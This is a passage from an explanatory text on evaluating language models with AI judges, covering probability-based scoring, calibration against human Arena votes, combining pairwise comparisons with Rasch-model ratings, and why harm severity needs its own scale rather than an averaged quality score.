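Many AI judges can provide a numerical score without a graded scale, because a language model assigns a probability to each word or symbol it might produce next. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge names the better answer with a single symbol, and the probability of the candidate's symbol is recorded. If the judge prefers the candidate with probability 0.7, the candidate gets 0.7 instead of a full win. Two models that the judge always prefers can therefore have different scores if its confidence in them differs.

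However, a judge's confidence that one answer is better does not measure how much better it is. A judge may be 99% sure that an answer with one wrong digit is worse than an otherwise identical one, but only 60% sure which of two essays is better when they differ in almost every respect. When the candidate is obviously better on every prompt, the probabilities all approach 1, and their average saturates as a win rate does.

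The order of the answers also affects these probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that the probabilities for the two orders may be inconsistent, and corrects for this before using them in a Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first, and B a probability of 0.6 when B comes first. The second result implies 0.4 for A, so A's average is 0.6.

A judge's raw confidence can also be too high. Kargi and Salinas (June 2026) calibrated their judges' scores against human votes from Arena. Each judge rated both answers on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and the researchers averaged the differences over the criteria and over both orders. They then converted the average difference s into a probability:

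P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

They chose β to make these probabilities fit the human votes that had a winner, leaving out any votes on the model they were rating. Each judge's average β was between 0.36 and 0.60. With β = 0.5, a lead of one point counts as 62% of a win and a lead of four points as 88%, while the usual method counts both as a full win.

Calibration reduced the average error of the judges' Elo ratings from 45.9 to 17.9 points across 55 models. The order of the models barely changed, with rank correlations moving by no more than 0.012. Before calibration, the judges had mostly rated strong models too high and weak models too low, and calibration corrected much of this. An AI judge may choose the slightly better answer nearly every time when people would split 60 to 40, so its win rates saturate sooner than human ones.

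The method still leaves considerable uncertainty about individual models. Kargi and Salinas used the errors on some models to set 90% intervals for others. The typical interval shrank from 132–261 points to 74–143, depending on which of the eight judges was used. Even 74 points is more than the 55 that separated the top 50 models on Arena in November 2026. The calibration also needs human votes on similar prompts, and it failed for some Qwen judges when the researchers used other collections of votes.

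### Combining comparisons with absolute ratings

An evaluator can also rate each answer on its own. In *HELM Instruct*, a Stanford project from February 2024, Zhang, Mai and colleagues had people and AI judges rate four models' answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. They argued that a relative score such as an Elo rating does not show how often a model makes things up or how much of a question it answers.

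Absolute ratings also have a ceiling. Several models were close to perfect on understandability, and the AI judges gave 5 out of 5 in most cases. The ratings were also more reliable when averaged. GPT-4's ratings of single answers had correlations of 0.66 and 0.56 with those of two groups of human raters, but for average scores on each set of prompts the correlations were 0.85 and 0.90.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combine the two kinds of evidence. They give each model a single ability, which has to explain both its comparisons and its ratings. For the comparisons, they add terms to the Bradley-Terry model for the position of the answers, their length, and the judge's preference for models from its own developer. For the ratings, they use a Rasch model, a type of model from educational testing. The log-odds of receiving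 one rating instead of the next one down are

ability − prompt difficulty − judge strictness − threshold for that step

Each step has its own threshold, so moving from 4 to 5 can be harder than moving from 3 to 4. A plain average would treat the steps as equal.

Combining ratings with pairwise results could help compare undefeated models, because the ratings may show which model is better if they haven't saturated too. Ratings can also be used to compare models that have no opponents in common, although the evaluator must allow for changes in the judges' strictness over time.

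Katoch and colleagues tested their combined method in simulations with 30 models and six ways of scheduling comparisons. In almost all settings, it recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than win rates or average scores did. The difference was largest when some models appeared much more often than others. These results are encouraging, but the combined method had an advantage because it allows for judge biases that the simpler methods ignore.

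The paper's evidence from real data is weaker. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it estimates a preference of 0.411 logits (about 71 Elo points) for models from GPT-4's developer, but gives no confidence interval. If these models were also better, GPT-4's verdicts alone could not separate favouritism from quality. The paper also reports that these models rose most after the correction, even though removing favouritism should lower them. The 95% interval for the estimated position bias, −0.253 to 0.076, includes zero.

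The evaluator must also decide how much weight to give comparisons and ratings. Katoch and colleagues weighted them equally and warn that the choice of weights matters. If the two measure different things, a joint fit will hide the disagreement, so it is sensible to fit each separately first.

### Why harm needs its own scale

Averaging is most dangerous when one scale measures helpfulness and another measures the severity of harm. Suppose a new version of a model is slightly more helpful than the old one on 990 of 1,000 prompts but gives potentially lethal medical advice on the other ten. If those ten answers count as "much worse", WildBench's rule gives the new version +48.5, a clear win. Each of the ten would have to count 49.5 times as much as an ordinary "much worse" verdict to bring the score to zero.

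No statistical method can determine that weight, because the levels of each scale have an order but no common unit. The data can't show how many slightly better letters would offset one dangerous instruction. Choosing the weight is a decision about acceptable risk, and readers can't see that decision when the results are averaged into a quality score.

Even a scale that covers only harm can mislead when averaged. Suppose two versions each answer 1,000 risky prompts.

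| Severity of harm | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30 | 10 |
| Serious | 5 | 5 |
| Critical | 0 | 2 |

If the levels count as 1, 2 and 3 points, total harm falls from 40 points to 26. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, it rises from 80 to 260. Both scales keep the levels in the same order. Reporting the count at each level avoids having to choose point values and lets the evaluator set a separate limit for critical failures.

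Raters should also judge the severity of each answer's harm without reference to the other answer. Two equally lethal answers tie in a comparison, and if one has clearer steps, a judge looking for helpfulness may even call it much better.

*HELM Instruct* scored harmlessness separately from its other criteria. GPT-4 was the best model overall, but Claude v1.3 had the highest average for harmlessness, though often by only a narrow margin. A single combined score would have hidden that difference.

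If one model has two critical failures in 1,000 prompts and the other has none, the difference could easily be chance, but people can still read the two failed answers and decide whether either is bad enough to stop the release.
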